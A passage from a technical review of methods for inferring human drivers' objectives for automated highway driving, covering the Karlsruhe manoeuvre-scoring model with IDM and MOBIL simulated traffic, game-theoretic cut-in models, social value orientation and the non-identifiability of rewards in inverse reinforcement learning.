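| Politeness, comfort | the lowest comfort feature among the surrounding vehicles |

The 500 runs take about 50 milliseconds on an eight-core laptop. If the true fall-back rate of an option is 12%, an estimate from 500 runs has a standard error of about 1.5 percentage points, which is precise enough to tell a risky gap from a safe one. The estimate can still be wrong if the simulated drivers behave differently from real ones.

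Risk here means emergency braking, whether or not a crash would follow. This definition avoids the difficulty with the collision weight in IRL, because recorded drivers do choose among options with different fall-back rates.

Wang and colleagues intend the politeness features to describe the vehicle that the car's action affects most, but the formula selects whichever vehicle is worst off. If a nearby van is moving slowly behind a truck for reasons unrelated to the car, the van determines the value for every option, and the features may not reflect the discomfort that the car causes to someone else. The dissertation replaces the lowest value with an average over all surrounding vehicles.

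### The drivers inside the simulation

The simulated vehicles follow two standard formulas. The intelligent driver model, which Huang and colleagues also used for vehicles that a candidate path cuts off, sets a vehicle's acceleration:

acceleration = a × [1 − (v / v₀)⁴ − (d* / d)²]

d* = d₀ + v × T + v × Δv / (2 × √(a × b))

Here v is the vehicle's speed, v₀ its desired speed, d the distance to the vehicle ahead and Δv the speed at which it is approaching that vehicle. The other parameters are the maximum acceleration a, comfortable braking b, minimum distance d₀ and desired time headway T. The first part makes the vehicle accelerate until it reaches its desired speed. The second part makes it brake when d is less than the desired distance d*, which grows when the vehicle is approaching the one ahead.

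For example, a car with a desired speed of 30 m/s might be travelling at 25 m/s, 60 metres behind a truck travelling at 22 m/s. With the dissertation's values for a normal driver (a and b of 2 m/s², d₀ of 2 metres, T of 1.5 seconds), the desired distance is 58 metres and the car brakes gently, at 0.85 m/s². Wang and colleagues cap the acceleration, because the original formula can produce impossible values, and extend the formula so that a car can adjust to a gap between two vehicles.

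The second formula decides when to change lanes. It is called MOBIL, short for "minimizing overall braking induced by lane changes", and it compares the accelerations that the first formula gives with and without the lane change. A vehicle changes lanes if

own gain + p × (gain of the new follower + gain of the old follower) > threshold

where p is a politeness factor. In the example, an empty left lane would let the car accelerate at 1.04 m/s² instead of braking at 0.85, a gain of 1.89. Suppose that a vehicle approaching on the left would then have to brake at 1 m/s², and that nobody is following the car in its present lane. Wang and colleagues found that a p of 0.9 and a threshold of 0.5 m/s² best fit 12,380 lane changes in the highD recordings. With these values the total is 1.89 − 0.9 = 0.99, so the car pulls out. If the other vehicle had to brake at 2 m/s², the total would be 0.09 and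 the car would stay where it is.

MOBIL uses only the accelerations at one moment and always produces the same decision in the same situation. To make the simulated drivers less predictable, the researchers turn the gains into probabilities and combine them with a second estimate based on whether a vehicle is already drifting sideways.

Another model predicts whether a driver will make room for a merging car, mainly from the distance, the time headway and the difference in speed. It learned from 3,320 recorded vehicles that yielded and 432 that did not. A model that always predicted yielding would be right 88% of the time on this data, but it would miss every driver who refused to yield, and those drivers matter most for safety.

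### Learning from the choices people made

Each option receives a score

q = 1 / (1 + exp(−θ · f))

where f is the list of seven features and θ the list of weights. This is logistic regression, a standard method for estimating yes-or-no outcomes. Training adjusts the weights so that the option the driver took scores close to 1 and the others close to 0. On the road, the option with the highest score wins.

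The training data come from highD and exiD, sampled once per second. After discarding unusable moments, the researchers had 253,331 frames for free lane changes and 23,154 for merging, and kept a quarter of each for testing. They place the decision to change lanes at the moment the car's sideways speed exceeds 0.25 m/s, a threshold above 98.1% of the sideways speeds in tracks without a lane change. Every later frame until the car is in the other lane also counts as a decision to change, although the car needs less time by then to complete the manoeuvre.

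The researchers assume that merging drivers aimed from the start for the gap they eventually took. A driver who tried to merge ahead of a van, was not let in, and merged behind it is therefore treated as having aimed for the second gap all along. Failed attempts disappear from the data, which probably makes the drivers look more cautious, or better at judging gaps, than they were.

On the test frames, the model picked the driver's option 94.4% of the time for merging and 79.5% for free lane changes. The second figure is only slightly better than the roughly 78% that always answering "keep lane" would score, since only 55,852 of the 253,331 frames carry a lane-change label. The overall accuracy also does not show how many of the lane changes the model recognised. Wang and colleagues suggest that merging is easier to predict because drivers usually take the first gap they see. If so, a rule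 that always picks the first gap might also come close to 94%, but they do not report its accuracy.

The lane-change model's weak result likely reflects differences between drivers, as the researchers suggest, or reasons for changing lanes that its seven features leave out, such as an approaching exit. Overfitting is unlikely, since the model fits seven weights to about 190,000 frames.

### Reading the weights

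Wang and colleagues scaled each set of weights to lie between −1 and 1 and printed them as follows.

| Feature | Merging | Free lane change |
|---|---|---|
| Speed | 0.5 | 0.183 |
| Completion time | 0.05 | 0.3 |
| Success | −1.0 | −0.15 |
| Comfort | 0.05 | 0.1 |
| Risk | −0.7 | −0.367 |
| Politeness, speed | 0.1 | 1.0 |
| Politeness, comfort | 0.15 | 0.25 |

They conclude that merging drivers prefer gaps that are likely to work and unlikely to end in a fall-back, while drivers changing lanes freely care more about not impeding others. The weights on risk and politeness fit this reading, but the weight on success contradicts it, because at −1.0 it gives a gap a worse score the more likely the merge is to succeed. The positive weights on completion time are also odd, because they reward slow manoeuvres.

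The most likely explanation is a misprint. Wang's dissertation gives the same numbers with these two rows swapped, and all four signs then make sense. For merging, completion time has a weight of −1 and success has a weight of 0.05, while for free lane changes the weights are −0.15 and 0.3.

The exchange also makes completion time the dominant feature for merging, while success by itself hardly counts. Failure still matters, because a failed attempt counts as the full 12 seconds. If a merge that takes four seconds when it works drops from a 100% to a 90% chance of success, the completion-time feature rises from 0.33 to 0.40, which adds a penalty of 0.067 points. The success feature adds only another 0.005. Drivers may well prefer gaps that are likely to work, as the researchers wrote, but almost all of the evidence for that preference is in the completion-time weight.

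Other details call for caution about the exact values. The dissertation redefines comfort and politeness, splits risk into two features and replaces the training formula, yet it repeats every weight from the paper to the last digit. Refitting the model would normally have changed them. In the paper, fall-backs in merging have a weight of −0.7. In the dissertation, that weight applies to emergencies that violate the safety rules, and fall-backs have a weight of −0.5. The dissertation's training formula, as printed, also contains a minus sign that would favour low scores, although the program picks the option with the highest score. None of this shows that the program is wrong, but if another team copied the published table into a vehicle, the vehicle could favour gaps it cannot reach.

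Even with the table's rows in the right order, only ratios of weights can be compared across its columns, as with IRL weights. The weight on risk is larger for merging (0.7) than for free lane changes (0.367), but its ratio to the weight on speed is smaller (1.4 against 2.0). In free lane changes, the speed of the worst-off neighbour has 5.5 times the weight of the driver's own speed, but few drivers are that generous. If the neighbour's speed usually differs little between options, a large weight has only a small effect on the choice. A driver who avoids pulling out in front of a fast car may also be protecting himself rather than being courteous.

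The weights let a developer trace a particular decision. In one of the paper's scenes, the car is behind a slow vehicle, another slow vehicle is in the left lane, and two vehicles on an on-ramp are about to enter the right lane. MOBIL moves right, where the lane is still empty. In the simulations, moving right has a fall-back rate of 34% and a speed feature of 0.68, compared with 0% and 0.77 for slowing down. With the weights printed in the paper, the difference in risk adds 0.125 points in favour of slowing down, and the difference in speed adds 0.016. If the decision looked wrong, a developer could check whether the 34% was realistic and whether its weight was too large.

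### Results in simulated traffic

For the merging test, the researchers generated 500 random scenes, each with two merging cars. They compared the learned policy with a rule from earlier work. Under that rule, the car heads for the gap it can reach first, assuming every gap keeps moving at constant speed.

| Time headways on the main road | Policy | Average merging time | Fall-backs in 1,000 merges |
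|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8–1.4 s | Closest gap | 8.1 s | 181 |
| 0.8–1.4 s | Learned | 6.2 s | 22 |
| 1.2–2.0 s | Closest gap | 5.3 s | 124 |
| 1.2–2.0 s | Learned | 4.5 s | 19 |

The learned policy was faster and safer. For example, in one scene, a car using the closest-gap rule keeps trying to merge ahead of a vehicle that does not yield, and has to stop on the ramp. A car using the learned policy initially aims for the same gap, with an estimated success rate of 86% and a fall-back rate of 12%. As it nears the end of the ramp, the fall-back rate rises, and the car switches to the gap behind.

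That advantage comes from looking ahead, which the closest-gap rule cannot do, so the comparison does not show how much the human weights contributed. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that they did not study in detail how the weights affect driving, but the dissertation suggests that even large differences in the weights change the driving little. Wang sorted the recorded drivers into groups and fitted separate weights for an aggressive and a defensive style. For merging, the weight on speed was 0.7 in the aggressive style and 0.4 in the defensive one, and the weight on comfort was 0.02 and 0.9. In dense traffic, the two styles still merged in similar times, averaging 6.09 and 6.24 seconds, with 23 and 19 fall-backs.

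The second test used 1,500 scenes on a three-lane highway with an on-ramp. The researchers ran them once with ordinary drivers and once with 20% of the vehicles set to follow 0.3 seconds behind the vehicle ahead and cut in dangerously.

| Other drivers | Policy | Lane changes | Fall-backs | Speed feature |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All ordinary | Never changes lane | 0 | 0 | 0.901 |
| All ordinary | MOBIL | 1,220 | 11 | 0.905 |
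| All ordinary | Learned | 158 | 0 | 0.911 |
| 20% reckless | Never changes lane | 0 | 26 | 0.896 |
| 20% reckless | MOBIL | 1,288 | 23 | 0.901 |
| 20% reckless | Learned | 199 | 6 | 0.907 |

The gain in speed is less than 1% of the desired speed, but the difference in fall-backs among reckless drivers is substantial. With ordinary drivers, MOBIL's 11 fall-backs happened when the car and another vehicle moved into the same lane from opposite sides. The learned policy detected the other vehicle's intention and turned back in time. It also changed lanes about an eighth as often as MOBIL. It is unclear whether people would have changed lanes that rarely, because the test did not compare the policies with human drivers. In the dissertation's version of the test, the learned policy made 280 lane changes with ordinary drivers instead of 158, and MOBIL still made 1,220.

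All of these results come from a simulator that Wang and colleagues built after finding existing ones unsuitable. The surrounding vehicles choose gaps, follow and change lanes using the same kinds of formula that the learned policy uses to predict them. The researchers randomise the vehicles' parameters and hide them from the policy, so its predictions contain errors. But the policy always has the right kind of model for the drivers it meets, which it would not have on a real highway. The researchers checked the simulator's realism by eye against recorded scenes. The dissertation's demonstrations on real vehicles used a rule-based policy at intersections and roundabouts, and its results for the highway policies come only from simulation.

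Even in these favourable conditions, there were 22 fall-backs to hard braking in 1,000 merges, or about one in every 45. None of these fall-backs is itself a crash, and the simulated traffic was dense, but at that rate a commuter who merges twice a day would experience one about every three weeks. Limiting the estimated risk halved the number to 11.

### How close this is to IRL

The method produces a short list of weights on features that people can understand, which is the most useful property of simple IRL. The weights also apply to actions that were not in the training. In the 2023 paper, the researchers left slowing down and speeding up out of the model's training because the recorded tracks made these hard to tell apart from keeping lane. They added both actions afterwards, and the resulting policy slowed down or sped up to let merging vehicles in. A cloned policy that only matched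 situations to labels could not have chosen an action absent from its training labels.

The dissertation's version is even closer, because it trains on the probability of each option relative to the others. Apart from the misplaced minus sign, this is the exponential formula of maximum entropy IRL with manoeuvres in place of candidate paths. In *Learning Safe and Human-like High-level Decisions for Unsignalized Intersections*, a follow-up on city junctions, Wang, Fernandez and Stiller distinguish their approach from IRL, which they say usually needs large neural networks that are hard to interpret. That is true of deep IRL, but Huang and colleagues' objective for US-101 was also a weighted sum of a few features.

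The main difference is that Huang and colleagues' objective can score any path, so in principle a planner can search for a better path than the ones it was given, while the Karlsruhe formula can score only whole manoeuvres from a fixed list. The driver behind the truck, for example, might do best to let the vehicle on the left pass and pull out three seconds later. The Karlsruhe program can keep its lane now and reconsider at the next step. But it scores "keep lane" by simulating a car that stays behind the truck to the end, so the score leaves out the main benefit of waiting.

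### A neural-network alternative from 2025

Qiu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *An Intention-Driven Lane Change Framework Considering Heterogeneous Dynamic Cooperation in Mixed-Traffic Environments*, combine behaviour cloning and IRL in one training procedure and replace the weighted sum with neural networks. Their program decides only whether to change lanes or stay, based on the car's own motion, the vehicle ahead and, above all, the vehicle behind in the target lane, whose driver will have to make room.

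The program calculates a cooperation score between 0 and 1 for that driver. One part of the score depends on driving style, which the program classes as aggressive, normal or conservative from the average, spread and maximum of the vehicle's speed and acceleration. The other part depends on the current distance and relative speed, and a small network sets the weight of each part. The Karlsruhe program also estimates whether others will yield, but uses the estimate inside its simulations, where it affects success, risk and completion time. Qiu and colleagues feed the score directly into the decision. A developer can read the score, but has no list of weights showing how it affected the choice.

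They report an accuracy of 96.98% on 5,295 two-second windows from 307 lane changes recorded on Interstate 80. Always answering "keep lane" would score 69% on their data, so their model beats that baseline by about 28 percentage points, compared with 1.5 for the Karlsruhe model. However, their task is easier because they kept only cars that changed lanes exactly once while in view, which excludes drivers who stayed in their lane throughout. The model therefore learns to recognise when a driver who is going to change lanes does so.

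## Objectives that account for other drivers' responses

Whether pulling into a short gap is a good idea depends on what the driver behind does next. If that driver slows down, the car that cut in reaches a faster lane at little risk, but otherwise both may have to brake hard. Huang and colleagues and the Karlsruhe researchers handled this by simulating the surrounding vehicles with formulas. But the driver behind also has objectives and guesses what the driver cutting in will do. Game theory, the mathematics of decisions whose results depend on other people's decisions, treats both drivers as making a choice.

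A driver's objective is harder to infer when the driver's choices depend on how others will respond. Someone who often cuts in may not mind the risk, or may have learned that people on this road make room. A record of the cut-ins fits both explanations, so to tell them apart an analyst has to estimate what the driver cutting in and the driver being cut off each want, and what each expects of the other.

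### A cut-in as a two-player game

Song (2026), in *Game-Theoretic Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Modeling Competitive Human Driving*, sets up such a game for the highD recordings. One driver chooses between cutting in and staying in lane. The driver behind the gap chooses between yielding and maintaining speed. Each combination of actions gives each driver a score, as in this example with invented numbers (the score of the driver who may cut in comes first):

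| | Driver behind yields | Driver behind maintains speed |
|---|---|---|
| Cut in | 2, −1 | −4, −3 |
| Stay | 0, −1 | 0, 0 |

Song solves the game with quantal response equilibrium, in which players choose better actions more often but sometimes make errors, and allow for each other's errors. Players choose by the noisily rational rule from maximum entropy IRL, with each action's expected score multiplied by a number λ. A higher λ means fewer errors.

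In Song's version, the driver behind responds to the cut-in. With λ = 1, that driver yields with probability exp(−1) / (exp(−1) + exp(−3)) = 0.88. The expected score is therefore 0.88 × 2 − 0.12 × 4 = 1.28 for cutting in and 0 for staying, so the first driver cuts in 78% of the time.

Now suppose the driver behind dislikes braking more, so that the penalty for yielding is 2.5 instead of 1. The probability of yielding drops to 62%, the expected score of cutting in drops to −0.27, and the first driver cuts in only 43% of the time. An analyst who studied only the first driver would see far fewer cut-ins and conclude that the driver had become more cautious, even though the driver's objective had not changed.

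The order of moves also matters. If both drivers decide at the same moment, each must anticipate the other, so the analyst has to solve for both probabilities together. With the original scores, the first driver then cuts in only 13% of the time and the driver behind yields 35% of the time. Drivers who never made errors could settle on one of two stable outcomes. Either the first driver cuts in and the other yields, or the first driver stays and the other keeps going.

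Repeated substitution solves this small game in a few steps, but larger games are much harder. Aguirre Salazar, Moatemri and Tatarenko (2026), in *Inverse Learning in 2×2 Games*, note that computing a quantal response equilibrium is as hard as computing a Nash equilibrium (the version without errors), for which nobody knows a generally fast method. Inferring the scores from behaviour is harder still, because a program may have to solve the game again for every set of scores it tries. One of their alternatives assumes that each player responds to the other's last action and makes the same kind of errors. They prove that this process always settles into a single long-run pattern, which a program can fit to data, and they test it on artificial games and simulated junctions. This approach seems less suited to highways, where two drivers usually meet once, for a few seconds, and have little time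 to settle into a pattern.

### What Song's models predict

Song defines a cut-in scenario by three conditions that must hold at the same time for at least one second. The gap in the next lane must be 1 to 4.5 seconds long, the speeds of the car and the vehicle behind the gap must differ by 0.9 to 8.9 m/s, and the car must be roughly alongside the gap. The outcome is a cut-in if the car completes a lane change within three seconds after these conditions end, and staying otherwise.

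Song describes cut-ins as aggressive manoeuvres that force the vehicle behind to brake, but the formal definition doesn't require braking. At 30 m/s, a gap of 4.5 seconds is 135 metres, and a car that moves into the middle of it has about two seconds of headway in front and behind. Many of the recorded cut-ins may therefore have been ordinary lane changes.

The Base model scores the two actions using measurements at one moment, such as the length of the gap and the time to collision (how soon two vehicles would collide if neither changed speed). The Enhanced model adds thresholds, such as whether a collision is less than two seconds away, and gives the driver behind separate scores for yielding and maintaining speed. The Advanced model also uses the previous half second of driving, and the Hybrid model adds short forecasts from the intelligent driver model. Song compares all four with a physics-based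 model that Bingtong Wang and four co-authors published in 2022. That model uses the same kind of game, but its designers chose the terms in its score from traffic theory.

In the table below, precision is the share of predicted cut-ins that happened, and recall is the share of real cut-ins that the model predicted.

| Model | Accuracy | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Physics-based | 59.8% | 4.4% | 39.0% |
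| Base | 75.1% | 46.7% | 33.4% |
| Enhanced | 76.4% | 51.0% | 24.0% |
| Advanced | 72.1% | 42.0% | 49.0% |
| Hybrid | 66.4% | 5.3% | 26.0% |

The abstract reports accuracy above 75%, precision up to 51.0% and recall up to 49.0%, but no single model achieves all three. The Enhanced model has the best precision but misses three quarters of the cut-ins. The Advanced model has the best recall, but its accuracy is below 75%. Always predicting "stay" would be right 78.5% of the time, more often than any of the models. Song acknowledges this and explains that training gave extra weight to cut-ins because a model that never predicts one is useless as a warning.

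For a car that has to react, the important figures are the numbers of misses and false alarms. In 1,000 predictions with the same mix of outcomes, 215 would concern real cut-ins. The Enhanced model would catch 52 of them and raise about 50 false alarms, while the Advanced model would catch 105 and raise about 145. After a miss, the car may still avoid a crash because it can see the other vehicle moving over, but it has a few seconds less warning. The 145 false alarms would do little harm if the car responded by easing off the accelerator, but braking hard each time would endanger the traffic behind.

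Song recommends the Advanced model for warnings and the Enhanced model for planning. A planner would also need to correct the predicted probabilities, because the extra weight on cut-ins makes them too high.

The physics-based model's reported precision of 4.4% is questionable, which makes its comparison with the learned models less reliable. Flagging samples at random would give a precision of 21.5%, the share of cut-ins in the data, so 4.4% would be much worse than guessing. In the same row of Song's results, the physics-based model recognised 39.0% of the cut-ins and 74.3% of the decisions to stay, which implies a precision of about 29%. Either the 4.4% is an error, or it comes from a different mix of data. If 29% is right, the learned models still have better precision, but the Enhanced model's precision is less than twice that of the physics-based model, rather than 11 times.

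### How much of this is a game?

In the Base, Enhanced and Advanced models, cutting in gets the same score whether the driver behind yields or not. Song openly acknowledges this simplification, but it removes the game from the prediction and leaves a one-driver choice model of the kind the Karlsruhe group trained. In the worked example, it would replace both the 2 and the −4 with a single number, so the probability of yielding would no longer affect the result. The better results in the table therefore show that the chosen features help to predict cut-ins, but they do not show that modelling the other driver's response helps.

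Chung, Talebpour and Hamdar (2025), in *Characterizing Lane-Changing Behavior in Mixed Traffic*, estimate the scores of both drivers together. They use 7,636 lane changes recorded by the sensors of Waymo's automated cars, mostly at city speeds. They first use a clustering program to sort each driver's behaviour into cooperative and uncooperative groups. They then use the situation before the lane change to estimate how much each driver gains from either kind of behaviour.

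They looked for social dilemmas, where both drivers would be better off cooperating but each has a reason not to. The driver changing lanes faced one in about 4% of lane changes, and the driver behind in about 11%. The game of Chicken, where each player wants the other to give way and disaster follows if neither does, was rare. This is a little surprising, because Chicken is a common model of traffic conflicts and one of the games that Aguirre Salazar and colleagues use for testing.

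Automated cars were in the cooperative group more often than human drivers, both when changing lanes and when another car moved in ahead of them. But Chung and colleagues acknowledge that the labels are open to interpretation and that the recordings contain inaccuracies. They present the study mainly as a demonstration of the method.

### Social value orientation

Another approach is to put the other driver's interests into a driver's own objective. Psychologists use the term social value orientation for how people divide rewards between themselves and somebody else. They express it as an angle φ:

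score = cos(φ) × own reward + sin(φ) × other's reward

A person at 0° is egoistic and considers only their own reward. Someone at 45° is prosocial and weights both rewards equally, and someone at 90° is altruistic and considers only the other person's reward. Negative angles describe people who want others to do worse, and psychologists call someone at −45° competitive.

If letting a merging car in lowers a driver's reward by 1 and raises the other driver's by 2, the driver yields when 2 × sin(φ) is greater than cos(φ), which is true for angles between about 27° and 90°. An observer who sees the driver yield can therefore narrow the range of possible values for φ, provided that the observer has estimated both rewards correctly.

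Schwarting, Pierson and colleagues (2019), in *Social behavior for autonomous vehicles*, applied this to 92 merges from on-ramps into congested traffic in the NGSIM recordings. They learned the reward functions from the recordings by IRL. For each driver, the program predicts a path for every candidate angle, finds which comes closest to what the driver does, and updates the angle as the merge goes on. It predicts the next few seconds by looking for a Nash equilibrium, in which every driver's plan is the best response to everyone else's.

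In the baseline, each driver plans alone and treats the others as moving obstacles that keep to their lanes. Modelling the merge as a game between egoistic drivers reduced the squared prediction error by 5%. Giving each driver the best fixed angle for that merge reduced it by 18%, and updating the angle during the merge reduced it by 25%, so most of the improvement came from the angles. A 25% cut in squared error is only a 13% cut in the typical distance between the predicted and actual positions.

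Whether the angle measures a social preference is less clear. In one merge, the driver behind appears egoistic after two seconds, prosocial after five, when the car drops back to open a gap, and egoistic again once the other car is in. A person's attitude to others is unlikely to change twice in a few seconds, so the estimate seems to describe what the car is doing at the moment. That is useful for prediction but is weak evidence of the driver's character. Schwarting and colleagues also found that merging drivers were more competitive than the others, but this may reflect the situation, since a merging driver's lane is ending.

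Zhou, Peng and Ma (2025), in *SocialTraj*, estimate the angle from three seconds of driving and pass it to a neural network that predicts the next five. They also tested the network with the same fixed angle for every driver:

| Angle | Average error, NGSIM | Average error, highD |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed at 0° | 0.33 m | 0.30 m |
| Fixed at 45° | 0.31 m | 0.28 m |
| Fixed at 90° | 0.36 m | 0.32 m |
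| Estimated for each driver | 0.28 m | 0.24 m |

Estimating the angle helped by only three or four centimetres compared with assuming that everyone is prosocial. Motion can also easily mislead, as in their example of a merge on Interstate 80. A car travelling at about 7 m/s receives an angle of roughly 135°, which they describe as strongly altruistic because the car leaves room for another to merge. But according to the formula, a driver at 135° wants to do badly. A simpler explanation for the car's motion is that the driver was stuck in slow traffic.

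A single angle also cannot distinguish a selfish driver from a reckless one who cares about nobody, including himself, as *SocialDriveGen* (2025) points out. The angle records only the balance between the two rewards, not how much the driver cares about either. *SocialDriveGen* also argues that drivers usually can't see where others are trying to go. They can therefore care about another driver's safety and comfort, but not about a hidden goal such as reaching an exit.

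### Predicting bad driving and copying it

An automated car can use a model of human cut-ins to predict what other drivers will do or to decide what to do itself. For prediction, the model should reproduce aggressive driving as accurately as possible, because a car that predicts a cut-in can open a gap in time. If the car uses the same model as its own objective, it will cut other drivers off.

In Song's Base model, the "safety" feature is 1 divided by the time to collision with the vehicle behind, so it grows as a collision gets closer. Its learned weight is +2, the highest value allowed in training. Song takes this to mean that drivers cut in when they feel safe, but a positive weight on this feature makes cutting in score higher when a collision is nearer. This may be harmless or even useful in a predictor, if cut-ins really are more common when vehicles are close together, but in a planner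 it would reward dangerous manoeuvres.

The two uses also need different training data. A predictor should learn from reckless drivers because the car will meet them on the road. For the car's own objective, the designer has to leave such drivers out or correct for them. In *Social Impact Regularization in IQ-Learn*, a master's thesis at Delft University of Technology, Koev (2026) tested what happens when neither is done, using artificial drivers at a simulated city junction. A program that learned from equal shares of egoistic, prosocial and altruistic driving crashed in 18% of runs and crossed the junction in only 24%. In most of the other runs, it ran out of time.

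Koev then added a term that pulls the learned reward towards an angle chosen by the designer. With the same training data, the program crashed in 29% of runs at 0°, 23% at 45° and 11% at 90°. The prosocial version crashed more often than the one without a chosen angle, though it got across in 46% of runs. Choosing the angle changed how considerate the program was, but all of these crash rates are far too high for a real car.

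Schwarting and colleagues keep the two uses separate in their algorithm, which estimates other drivers' angles in one step and chooses the car's own angle in the next. But they also argue that the car should copy people to some extent, because a car that behaves as people expect is easier to anticipate. They cite an analysis of crashes involving automated vehicles in California, in which human drivers had hit the automated car from behind in 57% of cases. They suggest that the car could become more competitive when merging, as people do. The argument for predictability is good, but it doesn't settle how competitive the car should be, because a car can also be predictable by signaling early and merging at a steady speed without forcing anyone to brake.

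Simulating bad driving is also useful for testing automated cars. *Generative Modeling for Adversarial Lane-Change Scenarios* (2025) describes drivers with angles approaching −90° as competitive and antagonistic. Simulated drivers of this kind can cut in front of an automated car thousands of times without endangering anyone.

Even when a car uses the model only for prediction, some errors are more dangerous than others. If the car mistakes an aggressive driver for a considerate one, it may pull out in front of someone who will not brake, whereas the opposite error makes it wait for a gap it could have taken. Correct predictions can also cause problems, because a car that correctly predicts who will yield can cut in front of those drivers every time, unless its own objective penalizes the braking it forces on them.

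## Why several objectives fit the same driving

Suppose that throughout a recording, traffic on a motorway moves at 33 m/s in the left lane and 28 m/s in the right, and that drivers with a free choice take the left lane 80% of the time. They may prefer the higher speed or the left lane itself, perhaps because trucks and merging cars stay out of it. The recording fits both explanations equally well. But in new traffic, with the left lane at 20 m/s and the right at 25 m/s, a car that learned to prefer speed would move right, while one that learned to prefer the left lane would stay there.

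Under noisily rational choice, the probability of choosing each lane depends only on the difference between the two scores. If a is the weight on each m/s of speed and b is the weight on being in the left lane, the left lane's score is higher by 5a + b in the recorded traffic. For drivers to choose the left lane 80% of the time, 5a + b must equal 1.386, and infinitely many pairs of weights satisfy this equation. The table shows how often drivers would choose the left lane under three of these pairs.

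| Speeds in m/s, left / right | Speed only (a = 0.277, b = 0) | Some of each (a = 0.139, b = 0.693) | Left lane only (a = 0, b = 1.386) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 33 / 28 (recorded) | 80% | 80% | 80% |
| 28 / 28 | 50% | 67% | 80% |
| 20 / 25 | 20% | 50% | 80% |

Filming a million more drivers in the same traffic would confirm the 80% but leave the weights just as uncertain. The program still returns a single pair of weights. With a small penalty on the squares of the weights, like the one Huang and colleagues used, it picks the fitting pair with the smallest sum of squares, and which pair that is depends on the units of speed. If the analyst measures speed in m/s, the program picks a = 0.267 and b = 0.053, and in the new traffic the car chooses the left lane 22% of the time. If the analyst first divides all speeds by 30 m/s to get numbers near 1, the same penalty puts almost all the weight on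 the lane, and the car chooses left 79% of the time.

The ambiguity is harmless as long as the car only encounters traffic like that in the recording, because all the objectives that fit the recording lead to the same decisions in such traffic. It matters when the traffic changes, when a designer adds terms to the objective, or when someone interprets the weights as a description of what drivers care about.

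### Rewards that cancel out

Some of the ambiguity has an exact mathematical form. In the usual notation, s is the state (the traffic situation at one moment), a is the action, and s′ is the state that follows. The dynamics are the rules or probabilities that determine which state follows which action. Ng, Harada and Russell proved in 1999 that the best policy stays the same if one replaces the reward r with

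r(s, a, s′) + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

where Φ is any function of the state and γ, a number below 1, makes later rewards count for less. This is reward shaping. Fu, Luo and Levine (2017), in *Learning Robust Rewards with Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, explain why it makes trouble for IRL. Demonstrations of the best policy can't distinguish the original reward from any of its shaped versions.

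For example, let Φ be 1 in the left lane and 0 in the right, and let γ be 0.9. Shaping then adds 0.9 points for moving left, subtracts 0.1 for each further step in the left lane, and subtracts 1 for moving back. A car that moves left and stays there gains 0.9 immediately and loses a discounted total of 0.9 over the rest of the drive, so its net gain is zero. The net gain is also zero for a car that moves back. An analyst who saw only the +0.9 would conclude that the driver enjoys changing lanes, although the driver may be indifferent.

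The cancellation depends on the dynamics. Suppose that everyone in the recording let the driver in, so the program attached the 0.9 points to the action of pulling out. On another road, the vehicle behind closes the gap and the car has to turn back. The car gains 0.9 points without reaching the left lane, where it would have lost them, and it can gain them again by trying again. The objective would therefore produce repeated aborted lane changes on this road, even if it reproduced human lane changes perfectly on the first.

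Uncertain outcomes add another kind of ambiguity. If pulling out is worth 2 points when the driver behind yields and −10 when he doesn't, and 90% of drivers yield, it is worth 0.8 points on average. An objective that gives pulling out 0.8 points whether or not he yields predicts the same behaviour, so the recording cannot show how much drivers mind the bad outcome. Where only half of drivers yield, the average falls to −4 points under the first objective but stays at 0.8 under the second.

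Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, prove that these two kinds account for all of the ambiguity when behaviour is noisily rational. Even an analyst who knew exactly how often the driver takes each action in every state could determine the reward only up to shaping and this trade between outcomes. That is enough in unchanged traffic, because every remaining candidate reward ranks all policies in the same order. If the analyst instead assumes that drivers always choose the best action, more ambiguity remains. The candidates then have the same best policy but can rank inferior policies differently.

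Their results on transfer are much less encouraging. If the dynamics or the discount γ change, the learned reward is no longer guaranteed to produce the right policy. Even when the dynamics change only slightly and in a single state, a reward that fits the data perfectly can be at the greatest possible distance from the true reward. This is because shaping terms cancel in the training traffic however large they are, so a small change in the traffic can leave a remainder that outweighs everything the driver cared about.

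These theorems describe worst cases over all conceivable rewards. Huang and colleagues fitted a weighted sum of a few features, which cannot represent most shaping terms, so their objective is less ambiguous than the theorems suggest. But using only a few features does not rule out ambiguity, since it arose in the two-lane example with just two.

### Scale and missing features

Fitted weights reflect both how strong a driver's preferences are and how consistently the driver acts on them. Skalse and Abate show that this mixing does not affect the ranking of policies, because a wrong guess about the driver's randomness only multiplies the whole reward by a positive number. Under the noisily rational model, no other mistake about the driver preserves the ranking. If an engineer needs only the best policy to be right, the model also works for any driver who takes the best action more often than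 any other action, whatever the pattern of errors.

The scale does matter once a designer adds a term by hand. Two drivers with identical trade-offs might have fitted weights on speed of 4 and 1 because one drives consistently and the other erratically. If the designer adds a fixed collision weight of −10 for both, a crash offsets 2.5 units of speed for the consistent driver and 10 for the erratic one. A car that imitates the erratic driver will therefore take more care to avoid crashes, although neither driver's attitude to crashes caused the difference.

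Preferences are also hard to infer when drivers are nearly indifferent. A driver who takes the left lane 51% of the time and one who takes it 49% of the time have slight but opposite preferences, and it takes thousands of choices to tell them apart. Skalse and Abate prove more generally that an arbitrarily small error in measuring behaviour can lead to a very different inferred reward.

A missing feature is worse than an undetermined weight because collecting more data makes the wrong answer look more certain. Suppose the drivers in the two-lane example also dislike the right lane's rough surface, which no camera records, and their true weight on speed is 0.1. Speed then contributes 0.5 to the left lane's lead, and the surface contributes the other 0.886. A program whose only feature is speed attributes the whole lead to speed and returns a weight of 0.277, nearly three times the true value.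 More film narrows the margin of error around 0.277.

### How far ahead the driver was looking

The drawbacks of a lane change usually come before its benefits. Suppose that changing lanes to pass a truck immediately takes away 2 points of comfort and then adds 0.5 points of speed per second. The driver is half a point worse off after three seconds and half a point better off after five. A driver who stays behind the truck may simply be looking three seconds ahead. A program that assumes the driver looks five seconds ahead will instead estimate that the driver values the extra speed at less than 0.4 points per second.

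A short planning window also stops shaping terms from cancelling. Kim, Jeong and colleagues (2026) point out in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with State-Dependent Foresight for Human Decision-Making* that over h steps these terms add up to γʰΦ(end) − Φ(start). The paths a driver could take start in the same state but can end in different ones, so the γʰΦ(end) term can differ between them. If a driver moves left because of something expected ten seconds ahead, a method that compares five-second paths has to explain the move by what happens within those five seconds.

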